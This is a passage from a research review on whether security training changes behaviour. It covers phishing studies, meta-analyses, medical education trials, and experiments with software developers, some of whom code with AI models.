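If the effects of training fade, an employer can keep repeating it. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) describes a study by Tóth and colleagues, who followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company throughout 2024. Each employee received up to ten fake phishing emails, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short lesson before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the lessons began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

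The study had no untrained control group. The halving is measured against a single month, and the lures varied from one that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36% of recipients, so harder-to-spot lures in January could explain some of the fall. The company also ran a compulsory online course and two awareness sessions during the year, so it is hard to credit the follow-up lessons in particular, though the researchers saw no significant short-term change after the awareness sessions. The lure that fooled 36% was a fake notice that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a program software teams use to track their work. One of the researchers told Help Net Security that developers were very likely to click on it, but warned that the samples for some departments were too small for firm conclusions.

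Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, and they treat this as evidence that immediate feedback works. But failures are rare, so most people who fail once would not fail again even without feedback. If every employee received ten emails, had a 5.1% chance of failing each one (the average for the year), and learned nothing, about 78% of those who failed at all would fail exactly once. The observed figure is lower, presumably because some people are more prone to clicking than others.

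Data from an American university show the same problem. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* covers 17 fake emails sent to 19,341 employees over almost four years. Among people who clicked on one email and saw the training page, 80% avoided the next, compared with 91% of those who had not clicked and so had not seen the page. The 80% figure therefore does not by itself show that the training worked.

Even if the training did halve the failure rate, Tóth and colleagues could not determine how long the effect lasts, because the company kept training employees throughout the year. They leave that question to future research. The failure rate was still low at the end of the year, which suggests that employees had not started ignoring the programme.

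### Knowledge, alertness and habit

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The German tests measured knowledge, which is what a person can do when asked, such as picking out the false address in a screenshot. Participants in those tests knew they were looking for phishing. Spotting an unannounced phishing email also requires either alertness, which is thinking of the risk without being prompted, or a habit of checking without having to think about it.

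Alertness may fade much faster than knowledge. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2016) had students phone 48 researchers at a Dutch university, pretend that the researchers' computers were sending spam, and ask them to install a program. Some of the researchers had earlier received a leaflet about such scams and a card holder printed with a warning. Of those who received these a week before the call, 9% complied, compared with 55% of those who received them two weeks before and 46% of those who did not receive them. The two-week group still remembered receiving and reading the material, but it no longer affected what they did.

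These percentages come from very few people, though. The 9% is one person out of eleven, and the 55% is six out of eleven. The researchers also counted anyone who couldn't recall the leaflet as untrained, which undoes part of the random assignment. And people can remember a leaflet without remembering its advice. The result is a reason to suspect that alertness can fade within weeks, but it doesn't measure how fast. It fits the conclusion in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that phishing is a problem of attention more than of knowledge, and that training against it works as a periodic reminder.

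There is even less evidence on whether training changes habits. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* estimates that 85% to 90% of the apparent tendency to click again comes from stable differences between people, not from the earlier click. After adjusting for these differences, it still found that clicking and seeing the training page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time. These estimates depend on statistical models because the university did not assign the training at random, but they provide no evidence that one lesson after a mistake usually creates a lasting habit of checking.

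### Courses, guides and reminders for developers

A yearly course mainly renews knowledge. If developers forgot at the rate of the German office's staff, they would have half of the initial gain or less for most of the year. The course would do little for alertness after the first few weeks. The San Diego hospital staff who had recently taken their annual course were no better at avoiding phishing than those who had taken it long before.

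An engineer setting up a test environment can use a guide to look up how to check for a route to the internet, so she does not need to memorise the steps. The instructions will remain complete as long as somebody keeps them up to date. But she will look for the guide only if she remembers that the risk exists, and sending it round once does nothing to keep her alert to that risk.

Reminders are better suited to that. They can be short, and a company can send them when the risk is present, for example when someone books computers for a security test. But *Personalized Guidelines for Design, Implementation and Evaluation of Anti-phishing Interventions* (2023) advises against frequent reminders because they cause fatigue. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, which draws on Bullée's experiments, also warns that repeating the same message over and over is ineffective.

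A habit would not last without regular practice, whatever first prompted it. An engineer who checks the network before every weekly test may soon do it automatically. A manager who decides on a release twice a year does so too rarely to form a habit, and would probably need a prompt at the time of the decision.

All of this is inferred from phishing and telephone scams. None of the studies described here measured how long training affects the code developers write. To do that, researchers would have to count the vulnerabilities in code that developers write just after a course and again months later, and compare them with those in the code of untrained colleagues. The effect might last longer than it does for phishing, because a programmer who uses a safe technique every day keeps practising it, and the code she has already written stays safe even if she forgets why she wrote it that way.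 It might fade sooner for a technique she needs only once a year.

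## What meta-analyses of security and professional training find

Most studies of security training are too small to give a precise answer on their own. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It is usually part of a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature by a fixed procedure so that they can't pick only the studies they like. Researchers have pooled dozens of studies of security training this way, and many more of continuing education for doctors and nurses, whose work may have more in common with an engineer's.

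### How pooling works

The researchers first convert each result to a common scale, such as the effect size d, and then take a weighted average:

pooled d = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect in study i, wᵢ is the study's weight, and vᵢ is its variance, which reflects how far chance could have moved the result. Large studies have a small variance, so they count for more. τ² (tau squared) measures how much the true effect varies between studies. For example, a game for students and a lecture for bank staff may not work equally well. Researchers who assume that every study estimates the same effect set τ² to zero.

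This choice can change the pooled effect a lot. Suppose a study with 50 people in each group finds a d of 0.8, and another with 500 in each group finds 0.1. If τ² is set to zero, the larger study gets 92% of the weight and the pooled effect is 0.16. If τ² is instead estimated from the disagreement between the two studies, a common method gives 0.22, which lowers the larger study's weight to 54% and raises the pooled effect to 0.42. The second approach, a random-effects model, suits training better because courses differ so much. But it gives small studies a lot of influence, which is a problem if their effects are inflated.

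Published studies probably overstate the effect of training because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results more often than null ones. Suppose that a course has a true effect of d = 0.2 and that many teams test it with 30 people in each group. In a study of that size, a result is statistically significant only if the measured d is at least about 0.52. If only significant results in favour of the course get published, every published effect, and therefore their average, will be more than two and a half times the true effect.

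A funnel plot charts each study's effect against its precision, and it looks lopsided if small studies with weak results are missing. In *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, Baki and Verma found no significant lopsidedness among the training studies they pooled. But they had only ten studies, the minimum they thought made the test worth running, so they could easily have missed a substantial bias.

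Pooling studies doesn't remove flaws in their designs. If thirty before-and-after studies each used an easier test the second time, averaging them gives a precise estimate that overstates the effect of training.

### Knowledge and behaviour

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies of people who use computer systems rather than build them. The last column of the table converts the pooled results into where the average trained person would rank among untrained people, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

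| Outcome | d | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among untrained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 77th (72nd to 82nd) |
| Predictors of behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 | 85th (72nd to 93rd) |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 | 64th (46th to 79th) |

The overall figure of 0.75 is the least useful of the three because it mixes what people know with what they do, and most of the studies measured what people know. In *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, Prümmer counts 48 studies that measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions and 33 that measured behaviour, so some must have measured both. Some of the behaviour studies relied on people's own reports of what they did.

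The result for behaviour is too uncertain to support Prümmer and colleagues' claim of "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". Multiplying d by π/√3, a standard conversion, gives the logarithm of the odds ratio. If 20% of untrained people fall for a phishing email, a d of 0.36 therefore implies that about 12% of trained people would. The two ends of the interval imply about 23% and 5.5%, so the studies are compatible with anything from training that does slight harm to training that prevents nearly three quarters of failures. The interval is wide because the studies were too few, too small or too inconsistent to narrow it.

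The San Diego hospital trial was larger, and its odds ratio of 0.905 converts to a d of about 0.06, so the true effect of ordinary embedded training is probably near the low end of the range.

The gap between knowledge and behaviour is also less certain than the two averages suggest. The averages differ by 0.66, but if the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.03 to 1.29. The gap is probably real, but it could be small or very large.

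The results by study design make the finding more credible. Training had a large effect on knowledge and attitudes whether researchers compared separate groups or tested the same people before and after. The effect of 0.36 on behaviour comes from studies that compared separate groups, which is usually the fairer test. Games and presentations had larger effects than discussions, but the variation between methods was not statistically significant. Effects also did not differ significantly between online and in-person training, between individual and group training, or between training that used one method and training that used several. Dividing 69 studies among so many categories leaves few in each, so some methods may well be better than others even though the differences were not significant.

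Prümmer argues on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog that the gap is too large to be explained by the familiar finding that intentions are easier to change than behaviour. She suspects that courses teach every kind of security behaviour the same way, although choosing a password and judging an email may need different methods.

Measurement probably explains some of the gap too. A quiz can test exactly what the course covered, often soon afterwards, whereas clicking on a link also depends on how busy someone is and how tempting the email is. These factors widen the spread of results, and since d is calculated by dividing by that spread, the same gain in skill produces a smaller d for behaviour. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if people used everything they had learned. Employers still need the training to work when people are busy.

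### Other reviews of security training

*A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* (2023), an earlier review by the same team, describes the kind of research behind these averages. Of its 142 papers, 89 tested a training programme, while the others proposed one or discussed theory and earlier literature. Most studies reported a benefit, whatever the topic or method. But most also lacked an experimental design, samples were often small, and many studies used participants who were not employees. The positive results are more likely due to weak testing than to every method being effective.

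Cybersecurity Dive quotes a German and Scottish team that tested a video about phishing in 2008. The team called its results a "best-case" scenario because the participants already had security in mind.

Bullée and Junger (2020), in *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, included only experiments, and found 19 studies with 37 effect sizes and 23,146 participants. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away information or access, as in phishing. Some interventions against it worked very well and others not at all. Intensive training did better than light training, and narrowly focused training did better than broad training. For AI developers, this would favour an exercise in finding the network paths out of a test environment over a general talk on AI risk. However, these comparisons are between studies, so the intensive courses may also have had keener participants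 or easier tests.

Two later bachelor's theses from the University of Twente attempted similar analyses, and their results show how much the pooled effect depends on which studies are included. Derksen (2022), in *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, searched for studies from 2015 to 2021 and found a pooled effect of 0.503. Seinstra (2023), in *Information security awareness training to combat social engineering attacks*, covered 2018 to 2023 and found 0.161, with a p-value of 0.141, which implies a confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.37. Derksen's estimate is about three times Seinstra's, although the periods overlap by four years.

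Poor reporting limits what meta-analyses can pool. Of the 82 studies in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, 45 lacked the data to calculate an effect size, often because the researchers hadn't stated how many people were in each group. Only 12 studies of training were usable, and Baki and Verma dropped two of those as outliers, including *School of Phish*, the trial with 515 participants. Across the remaining ten, the effect of training was 0.68 for recognising phishing emails and 1.68 for fake websites, on a scale almost identical to d. Both figures are well above the Leiden team's 0.36 for behaviour, but they measure accuracy in detecting phishing. Some studies tested this by asking participants to label examples, which tests knowledge more than behaviour.

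Baki and Verma also describe two studies in which training helped novices and intermediates but not experts. The researchers had sorted people by their scores on a first test, so this pattern would appear to some extent even if training helped everyone equally. Some of the lowest scorers were probably unlucky that day and would have improved without training, while some of the highest had been lucky and would have slipped back. The experts may also have already known the material, in which case courses aimed at skilled engineers might help less.

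Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, included only tests that sent people fake phishing emails without warning. From 11 comparisons with 5,387 people, they calculated that trained people failed 0.4 times as often as untrained people. The 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.3, so training might reduce failures by 90% or increase them by 30%. They searched the literature in March 2019, before the large trials in Zurich and San Diego, each of which had more participants than all 11 comparisons combined. Of the 48 papers they reviewed, only eight clearly described a control group. None mentioned preregistration, which means publishing an experiment's plan beforehand so that researchers can't later pick the analysis that looks best.

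A narrower review, *Do SETA Interventions Change Security Behavior?* (Nwachukwu, Vidgren and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar conclusion without pooling results. It examined 21 studies of security education, training and awareness (SETA) programmes from nine leading journals. It concluded that such programmes have the potential to change behaviour, but that knowledge of what makes one effective is still largely "anecdotal". Almost every research team had designed its own training, so the studies were hard to compare. Some measured only whether people intended to follow the rules.

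In one study in that review, Jenkins and colleagues measured both intentions and behaviour, and found that people were less likely to act on their intentions when following the policy took more effort. In another study, students had lectures on phishing and each received a "super-secure code" in a sealed envelope, but 32% gave the code away in response to a fake email.

Averages also don't show how much risk remains after training. *A Systematic Review of Residual Risk in Cybersecurity Awareness Training*, which covers 26 studies from 2008 to 2025, reports that often more than 10% of people still fell for phishing after training. If each person has an independent 10% chance of clicking, an attacker who writes to 50 of them has a better than 99% chance of at least one click. A course that halved the failure rate from 20% to 10% would show a large benefit in a meta-analysis but barely reduce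 this attacker's chance of success. A developer course could likewise leave most of the risk in place if one badly isolated test environment is enough to cause an incident.

### Doctors and nurses

Medical researchers have much better evidence, because they have run many randomised trials measuring what professionals do and what happens to their patients. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund et al., 2021), a systematic review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 215 studies of courses, seminars and workshops, with more than 28,000 health professionals. Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* (Giguère et al., 2020) covers 84 studies of articles, guidelines and other documents.

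The table shows results for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a doctor followed a recommendation, in percentage points relative to no intervention. Half of the results lie within the range in the last column.

| Type of education | Outcome | Median effect | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Professional practice | 4.0 | 0.3 to 13.0 |
| Meetings | Patients' health | 0.1 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
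| Printed materials | Professional practice | 4 | 1 to 9 |
| Printed materials | Patients' health | 2 | −0.5 to 9 |

The effect of meetings on practice is adjusted for how well each group was doing at the start. If trained doctors go from following a recommendation 50% of the time to 60%, while untrained doctors go from 50% to 54%, the effect is 6 points. The weighted average effect was 6.79 points for practice and 3.30 for patients. Both averages were well above the medians, so some comparisons with large effects pulled them up.

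Forsetlund and colleagues give a 95% interval of 6.62 to 6.97 points for the average effect on practice. But a quarter of the comparisons found an effect below 0.3 points, and another quarter found one above 13. The narrow interval describes the average of these past courses, so there is little reason to expect the next course's effect to fall within it.

Both reviews rate the evidence for these effects on practice as moderately certain. The median effects are the same for meetings and printed materials, though a document costs far less than a workshop. These medians come from different trials, with different doctors and recommendations, so they don't prove that the two work equally well. *‘It depends’*, an overview of 86 reviews, also cites Grudniewicz and colleagues, who concluded that printed materials had no effect on the knowledge or behaviour of primary care doctors or on their patients.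 Still, a company planning an expensive course would have reason to test it against a well-written guide.

The gap between knowledge and behaviour appears in medicine too. *Effective in-service training design and delivery* summarises a meta-analysis of 31 studies by Mansouri and Lockyer (2007), in which continuing medical education had a medium effect on doctors' knowledge and a small effect on their performance and their patients. A field that measured only knowledge could easily miss this gap. The reviews covered by *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?* often reported gains in knowledge and skills, but none found a study that measured practice.

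Forsetlund and colleagues also looked at why some meetings worked better than others. Effects were larger in trials with a high risk of bias and in trials with incorrect data analysis, as one would expect if weak studies overestimate effects. Effects may also be larger when attendance is good, when professionals were doing badly beforehand, when the desired behaviour is simple, and when a respected colleague does the teaching. Courses that set goals or gave people feedback on their performance also seemed to do better.

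Surprisingly, lectures appeared to do better than interactive sessions, and courses that included skills training appeared to do worse. Mansouri and Lockyer had found interactive teaching more effective. Forsetlund and colleagues made these comparisons between trials, not between randomly assigned groups, and they tested 22 characteristics one at a time, so about one would look important by chance alone. The few trials that directly compared interactive sessions with lectures were too weak to settle which works better.

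Six studies in the review compared meetings with other measures, including text messages, fees and changes to office systems. Professionals who attended meetings followed the recommended practice about 10 percentage points more often than those who received the other measures. The certainty is low, and the comparison doesn't cover every technical safeguard, but it suggests that changing a system won't always work better than teaching.

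### Doctors, office staff and engineers

In most respects, doctors are a better guide than office staff to how AI developers might respond to training. Doctors and developers both have long technical training and exercise judgement in their main work, whereas phishing is a distraction from an office worker's job. A doctor usually has time to consult a guideline, as an engineer does before running a test. Most of the harm from a doctor's mistake falls on patients, and much of the harm from a developer's falls on users or outsiders. The clinical trials also measured whether people carried out a recommended practice, and configuring a test environment properly is more like that than like leaving a phishing email alone.

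If the median improvement for doctors held for developers, a course or guide would raise the share of test environments that get a proper network check from, say, 60% to 64%. That could be worth the money, because a few hours of teaching cost little and a single incident may cost a great deal. But 36% of environments would still not get a proper check.

Training may have a smaller effect on developers than on doctors. Medical courses can often teach a practice that earlier trials have shown to help patients, while experts still disagree about which safety practices work for AI systems. A doctor can usually prescribe the recommended drug on her own authority, but an engineer may need a manager's permission to delay a release. Decisions about AI systems are also often complex, and educational meetings seemed to work less well for complex behaviours.

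Developers also have some advantages over doctors. Doctors who started from a low level seemed to gain more from training, and AI companies may have more room for improvement because they adopted many of their safety practices only recently. The larger advantage is that one engineer's fix to shared software can protect every later test, whereas a doctor has to apply what she learned with each patient. The clinical trials can't show how often a course would lead to such a fix.

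Office staff are still a better guide than doctors to whether busy people will read something they didn't ask for, because doctors who attend a workshop have set aside time for it.

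## Controlled experiments with software developers

Experiments with programmers are more relevant to AI developers than studies of doctors, because programmers write software and researchers can examine their code. Ryan, Stol and Roedig (2023), in *Studying Secure Coding in the Laboratory*, found 16 such experiments among more than 100 studies of secure coding published since 2016. Most of the 16 tested a tool, a library, a source of documentation or an instruction, and none set out to test a course. They mainly show what developers do with the knowledge they already have.

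### Knowing how, and being asked

If a website stores its users' passwords as plain text, anyone who copies the database has them all. The usual protection is hashing, in which the site runs each password through a function that is practically impossible to reverse and stores only the result. When a user logs in, the site hashes what she typed and compares it with the stored result. A careful developer also adds a random string, called a salt, to each password so that identical passwords give different results, and chooses a slow function to slow down guessing.

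In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) gave 40 computer science students at the University of Bonn a day to write the registration process for a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use, without mentioning security. Of the 20 students who were asked for secure storage, 14 attempted it and 12 at least hashed the passwords. Of the 20 who weren't asked, two attempted it and neither succeeded.

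Ignorance explains only part of this. Eight of the students who weren't asked said they hadn't known that hashing and salting were important, and two more wrongly believed their passwords were already secure. A course could have helped those ten. Of the others, two had tried and given up, three had focused first on getting the program to work, two said security wasn't part of the task, and three knew it was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. The students gave these explanations afterwards, and some may have been embarrassed to admit what they didn't know.

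Students who had taken more security classes did not do significantly better. But the odds ratio was 1.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 7.0, so the classes could have helped a great deal or done harm. The study provides strong evidence for the effect of asking, but almost no evidence about the effect of courses.

Many of the students who had left passwords unprotected said they would have protected them for a real employer. To find out whether working programmers would do so, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers, for €100 or €200 each, to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos. They left one freelancer out of the main comparison because he suspected a study. Of the 21 who were asked for secure storage, 13 hashed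 the passwords in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't asked.

Selection may account for some of that gap, because the researchers randomly assigned freelancers to groups before offering them the job. At €100, 11 of 31 accepted when the offer mentioned security and 12 of 18 when it didn't, so the mention may have deterred people who couldn't do the work. At €200, similar shares accepted (14 of 20 and 11 of 14), and the gap remained, with 8 of 12 hashing the passwords when asked and 3 of 10 when not.

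Knowledge did matter once freelancers were asked for security. The supposed employer asked the 18 freelancers who had submitted plain-text password storage whether they could also store the passwords securely. Half had responded within about three hours, and one called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes. Twelve of the 18 switched to hashing, but only four of those scored 6 out of 7 for security, the highest score anyone reached. The other eight scored 1 or 2, mostly because they used an outdated function without a salt. The remaining six freelancers used methods that anyone, or anyone with the key, can reverse. One of these six used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different alphabet, and thought it was "very tough to decrypt".

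So the request for security got freelancers to act, and their knowledge determined how well they did it. A course on good methods would have helped the eight who used weak hashing and the six who used reversible methods, but only once somebody had asked for security. It might also have led more freelancers to protect the passwords unasked, though they overestimated how often they do so. Thirty said they store passwords securely even without an instruction, but 14 of those 30 had just submitted an insecure first version.

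Naiakshina's doctoral thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), adds 36 developers from various companies. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better methods than either the students or the freelancers. Asking them for security still made a significant difference.

The programming framework, the ready-made code on which developers build, also mattered. Half of the Bonn students used Spring, which has a built-in feature for storing passwords securely, and half used JSF, which leaves developers to write their own. Everyone who used Spring's feature scored 6, while the students who attempted secure storage in JSF scored between 2 and 6. But none of the ten Spring users who weren't asked for security turned the feature on. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) had already concluded in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, the first part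 of the same project, that a feature developers must switch on is not enough. A default that hashes passwords unless someone deliberately turns it off would have made all ten students' password storage secure without any teaching.

Less direct prompts seem to have less effect. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), 138 people wrote a short piece of code to store a password, and half had to write a specification for the code first. The group that wrote specifications stored the password slightly more securely. Across both groups, only 38% of people hashed the password and 14% salted it.

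Warning developers at the moment they make a mistake looks more promising. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 programmers, in which a code library displayed a warning and advice when someone used it insecurely. Of those who saw the warning, 73% improved their code. This resembles embedded phishing training, which gives advice after someone clicks on a link, except that the developer can still correct the mistake.

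These experiments suggest that AI companies should teach the people who write the requirements. An engineer told to "set up a test environment" may do only that. If she is told to "set up a test environment with no route to the internet, and show how you checked", she has a reason to use what she knows about networks, and her manager will notice if she doesn't know enough.

### Twelve developers and an AI model

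Developers now often have an AI model write their code, which changes what there is to teach. Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) tested security training for developers working this way in *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*. Twelve developers, six with up to five years of experience and six with more, built parts of a system for managing user accounts, such as login, password reset and administrator roles. They all worked in person on prepared laptops with the same version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so any improvement had to come from the developers, not a better model.

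In the first run, the developers prompted the model however they liked. They then received a training package with three parts: lessons on security, a scheme for working out which layer of the software should contain each protection, and a prompt template. The template had them specify what a feature should do, which software versions it would run on, how it should handle logins, permissions, invalid input and errors, and what security assumptions applied. In the second run, they used the template to build a different set of features, starting again from an empty project. Half the developers built one set of features first and half built the other first, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets would largely cancel out.

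Two of the researchers then read all 24 programs and recorded each weakness they could confirm.

| Severity of weakness | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 24 | 5 | −79.2% |
| High | 80 | 54 | −32.5% |
| Medium | 38 | 33 | −13.2% |
| Low | 20 | 19 | −5.0% |
| Total | 162 | 111 | −31.5% |

The main measure was a score that counts a critical weakness as 4 points, a high one as 3, a medium one as 2 and a low one as 1. The total fell 38%, from 432 to 267. Nine developers improved, one got worse and two stayed the same (p = 0.0059). The result looks a little less uniform if all weaknesses count equally. By that count, eight developers improved and two got worse, and 25 of the 51 weaknesses that disappeared were from two people.

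The number of programs with at least one critical weakness fell from ten to four. That would be a valuable improvement, but eleven of the twelve programs written after the training still had at least one weakness rated high or critical, which may be all an attacker needs.

Improvement also depended on the kind of weakness. Flaws in permissions, such as letting one user open another's documents, fell from 30 to 14, and flaws in authentication and password recovery fell from 47 to 26. Flaws in cryptography and the handling of secrets barely changed (16 to 15), and flaws in browser sessions stayed at 8. Flaws in protection against overload and repeated password guessing rose slightly, from 13 to 15. Kharma and colleagues suggest that training helped where a developer can state the requirement in a prompt, such as "Only the owner may open this document." Good cryptography depends more on expertise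 and on the framework's defaults.

### What the training result can support

The study had no untrained control group, and the training always came before the second run. By then, the developers had already spent one run getting used to the model, the starter project and this type of system. Kharma and colleagues argue that practice is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent improvement, noting that they alternated the feature sets and reset the project. But alternating the sets controls for differences in difficulty rather than for practice, and developers keep what they learned from writing the first version even after the project is reset.

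Permissions and credentials, which the training emphasised, improved most. This is some evidence that the training helped, but anyone who builds a user-account system twice also gets most of their practice in those areas, which could explain the same pattern.

Even if the package worked, the teaching may not have caused the effect. A developer who fills in a template with a field for permissions will mention permissions, whether or not she has had a lesson about them. If the template caused most of the effect, a company could build it into its coding tools and skip the class. To find out, researchers would need a group that got only the template.

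Two of the paper's authors reviewed the programs, and the paper doesn't mention any attempt to hide from them which programs were written after the training. They assessed the programs independently and had rules for settling disagreements, which limits careless errors but not the effect of a shared expectation that the training would work. That expectation could have influenced whether they rated a weakness critical or high, and the most impressive result, the fall from 24 to 5, depends on those ratings.

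There was also no later follow-up. The developers used the method when they had just learned it and knew that someone would examine the result. Some of them may have stopped filling in the template a month later, when they had a deadline. But the effect might last longer than that of a lesson on phishing, because the template stays on the screen.

The experiment makes it plausible that developers can get much safer code from the same model by telling it more. It is weaker evidence that teaching developers about security leads them to do this.

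### Freelancers with and without Gemini

A larger study compared developers using different tools but did not train anyone. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 159 developers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. For $60, each wrote a small Python web application where users register, log in and keep a list of links. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then gave each program a point for each of five common problems it avoided.

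Among the 138 programs that worked, the average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from Gemini.

More surprisingly, the 82 developers who reported some security experience scored lower on average (1.95) than the 56 who reported none (2.20). After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.10), so a large benefit from experience looks unlikely, and experience may have made no difference or been associated with somewhat worse code.

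"Security experience" was loosely defined, however. Developers reported it themselves, and it could mean a course, a certificate, a job at a security company or tinkering at home, so someone who took one course years ago counted the same as a specialist. The experience was also not randomly assigned. The result is a reason to doubt that security training listed on a CV predicts secure code, but it does not test the effect of a good course.

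Without AI, developers with and without experience scored almost the same (1.81 and 1.80). With paid Gemini, experienced developers averaged 2.00 and inexperienced ones 2.68. Jost and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may have been overconfident, or that inexperienced ones relied more on Gemini or asked it more pointed questions about security. Chance is another good explanation, since the comparison involves only 31 and 19 people and is one of several the researchers could have picked out.

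General programming experience was associated with more secure code. The paper's table gives an odds ratio of 1.23 for an increase of one standard deviation (about five years), but its text also gives 1.43. Either way, experience explained little of the variation between developers, and years of practice are hard to reproduce in a course.

The results for individual flaws are more useful for deciding what to teach. Of the programs written without AI, 40% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those written with free Gemini and 20% with paid Gemini. But between 93% and 96% of programs in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent it, though all had been asked to think about security. A general request doesn't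 help much with a risk that the developer doesn't bring up and that doesn't appear in the model's output.

### What knowledge is worth when a model writes the code

AI models can behave rather like the Bonn students. Kharma and colleagues cite work by Khoury and colleagues in which ChatGPT often wrote insecure programs, although it could recognise and explain the vulnerabilities when asked. One freelancer in the Gemini study said that Gemini's first version of the registration page tried to store passwords in plain text. In such cases, the developer needs to know that passwords need protection, but not how to write the hashing code.

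Developers used to need to know the name of a good hashing function and how to call it correctly, but a model can now supply both, which changes which lessons are worth teaching. They still need to recognise that a risk exists and describe what would count as safe. Kharma and colleagues' template is one way to write that description, and it seems to have worked best for requirements that are easy to put into words.

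A developer who uses an AI assistant also needs to judge the code it generates. In the Gemini study, developers rated the security of their own programs above 5 on a seven-point scale on average, but the programs avoided only about two of the five problems. One participant trusted the generated code because he was "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to tell whether it was insecure. Several experienced developers said that they checked Gemini's suggestions against what they knew, but the scores provide no evidence that those with security experience checked well enough to produce safer programs.

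Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI assistance makes code more or less secure. Jost and colleagues recount that Perry and colleagues found that 47 participants wrote less secure code with an AI assistant, Sandoval and colleagues found little difference among 58 students, and Asare and colleagues found that using an assistant was associated with more secure solutions to a harder problem. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, attribute much of the conflict in this literature to inconsistent methods. The experiments also used different models, and newer ones have already replaced those that Kharma and Jost used.

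If newer models protect passwords and check permissions without being asked, a course on those subjects will change less, because the untrained developer's code will already be safe. Knowledge of the particular situation should stay useful for longer. Suppose an engineer has a model configure the environment for a hacking test. The model may be able to block network traffic in every possible way, but if her prompt doesn't mention that a contractor's machines are on the same network, somebody has to know that this matters and check.

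Many coding tools also let a team write standing instructions that the model receives with every task, which gives an informed developer a new way to protect colleagues' work. An engineer could add "never open a route to the internet from a test environment". None of these experiments measured the effect on colleagues' work, because each participant worked alone.

### Bonus points for fewer warnings

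Developers may also know about a problem and leave it because fixing it brings them nothing. Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026), in *Security Incentivization*, tried to change that with bonus points in a software course at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. The 84 students worked in 14 teams and spent a semester writing multiplayer Android games. Eight teams could earn the bonus for better results from automatic security scanners, and six for better results from a scanner of general code quality. All teams received both kinds of report, so the two groups had the same information but different incentives. The bonus was up to 20 points on top of 200, enough to raise a student's mark by a full grade.

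The measure was the number of issues per line of code:

Q = I / L

I is the number of issues that three scanners report, and L is the number of lines. The researchers scanned the code at the end of each of three stages. In the second and third stages, the teams in the security condition could earn

bonus = 10 × (1 − Q₂ / Q₁)

where Q₁ is the density at the end of the previous stage and Q₂ the density now. A team whose density went up got nothing but lost no points. If a team goes from 60 issues in 1,000 lines to 90 issues in 3,000 lines, its density falls from 0.06 to 0.03 and it earns 5 points.

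The median density was 5 issues per 100 lines in the security condition and 8 in the other. A regression gave a log-odds coefficient of −0.396 (p = 0.034). This corresponds to a fall in average density from about 9.8 issues per 100 lines to about 6.8, or roughly 30%, which would be a large effect for an incentive of a few bonus points.

The bonus may not have caused the difference. Rass and colleagues assigned four whole course sections, two to each condition, instead of randomly assigning students or teams. Three of the four instructors taught in only one condition, so a teacher who cared about clean code could have produced the difference.

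There was also a gap before anyone could earn a bonus. The paper's regression coefficients imply that, at the end of the first stage, teams in the security condition had on average 68% fewer issues in their server code and 45% fewer in their phone apps. These teams already knew about the bonus, so they may have been careful from the start. But the bonus rewarded improvement, so writing clean code early left them less to gain. When the researchers controlled for the stage and the part of the program, the difference between the conditions was no longer significant (p = 0.28), and the gap in issue density did not clearly widen once the bonus began. With so few teams, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

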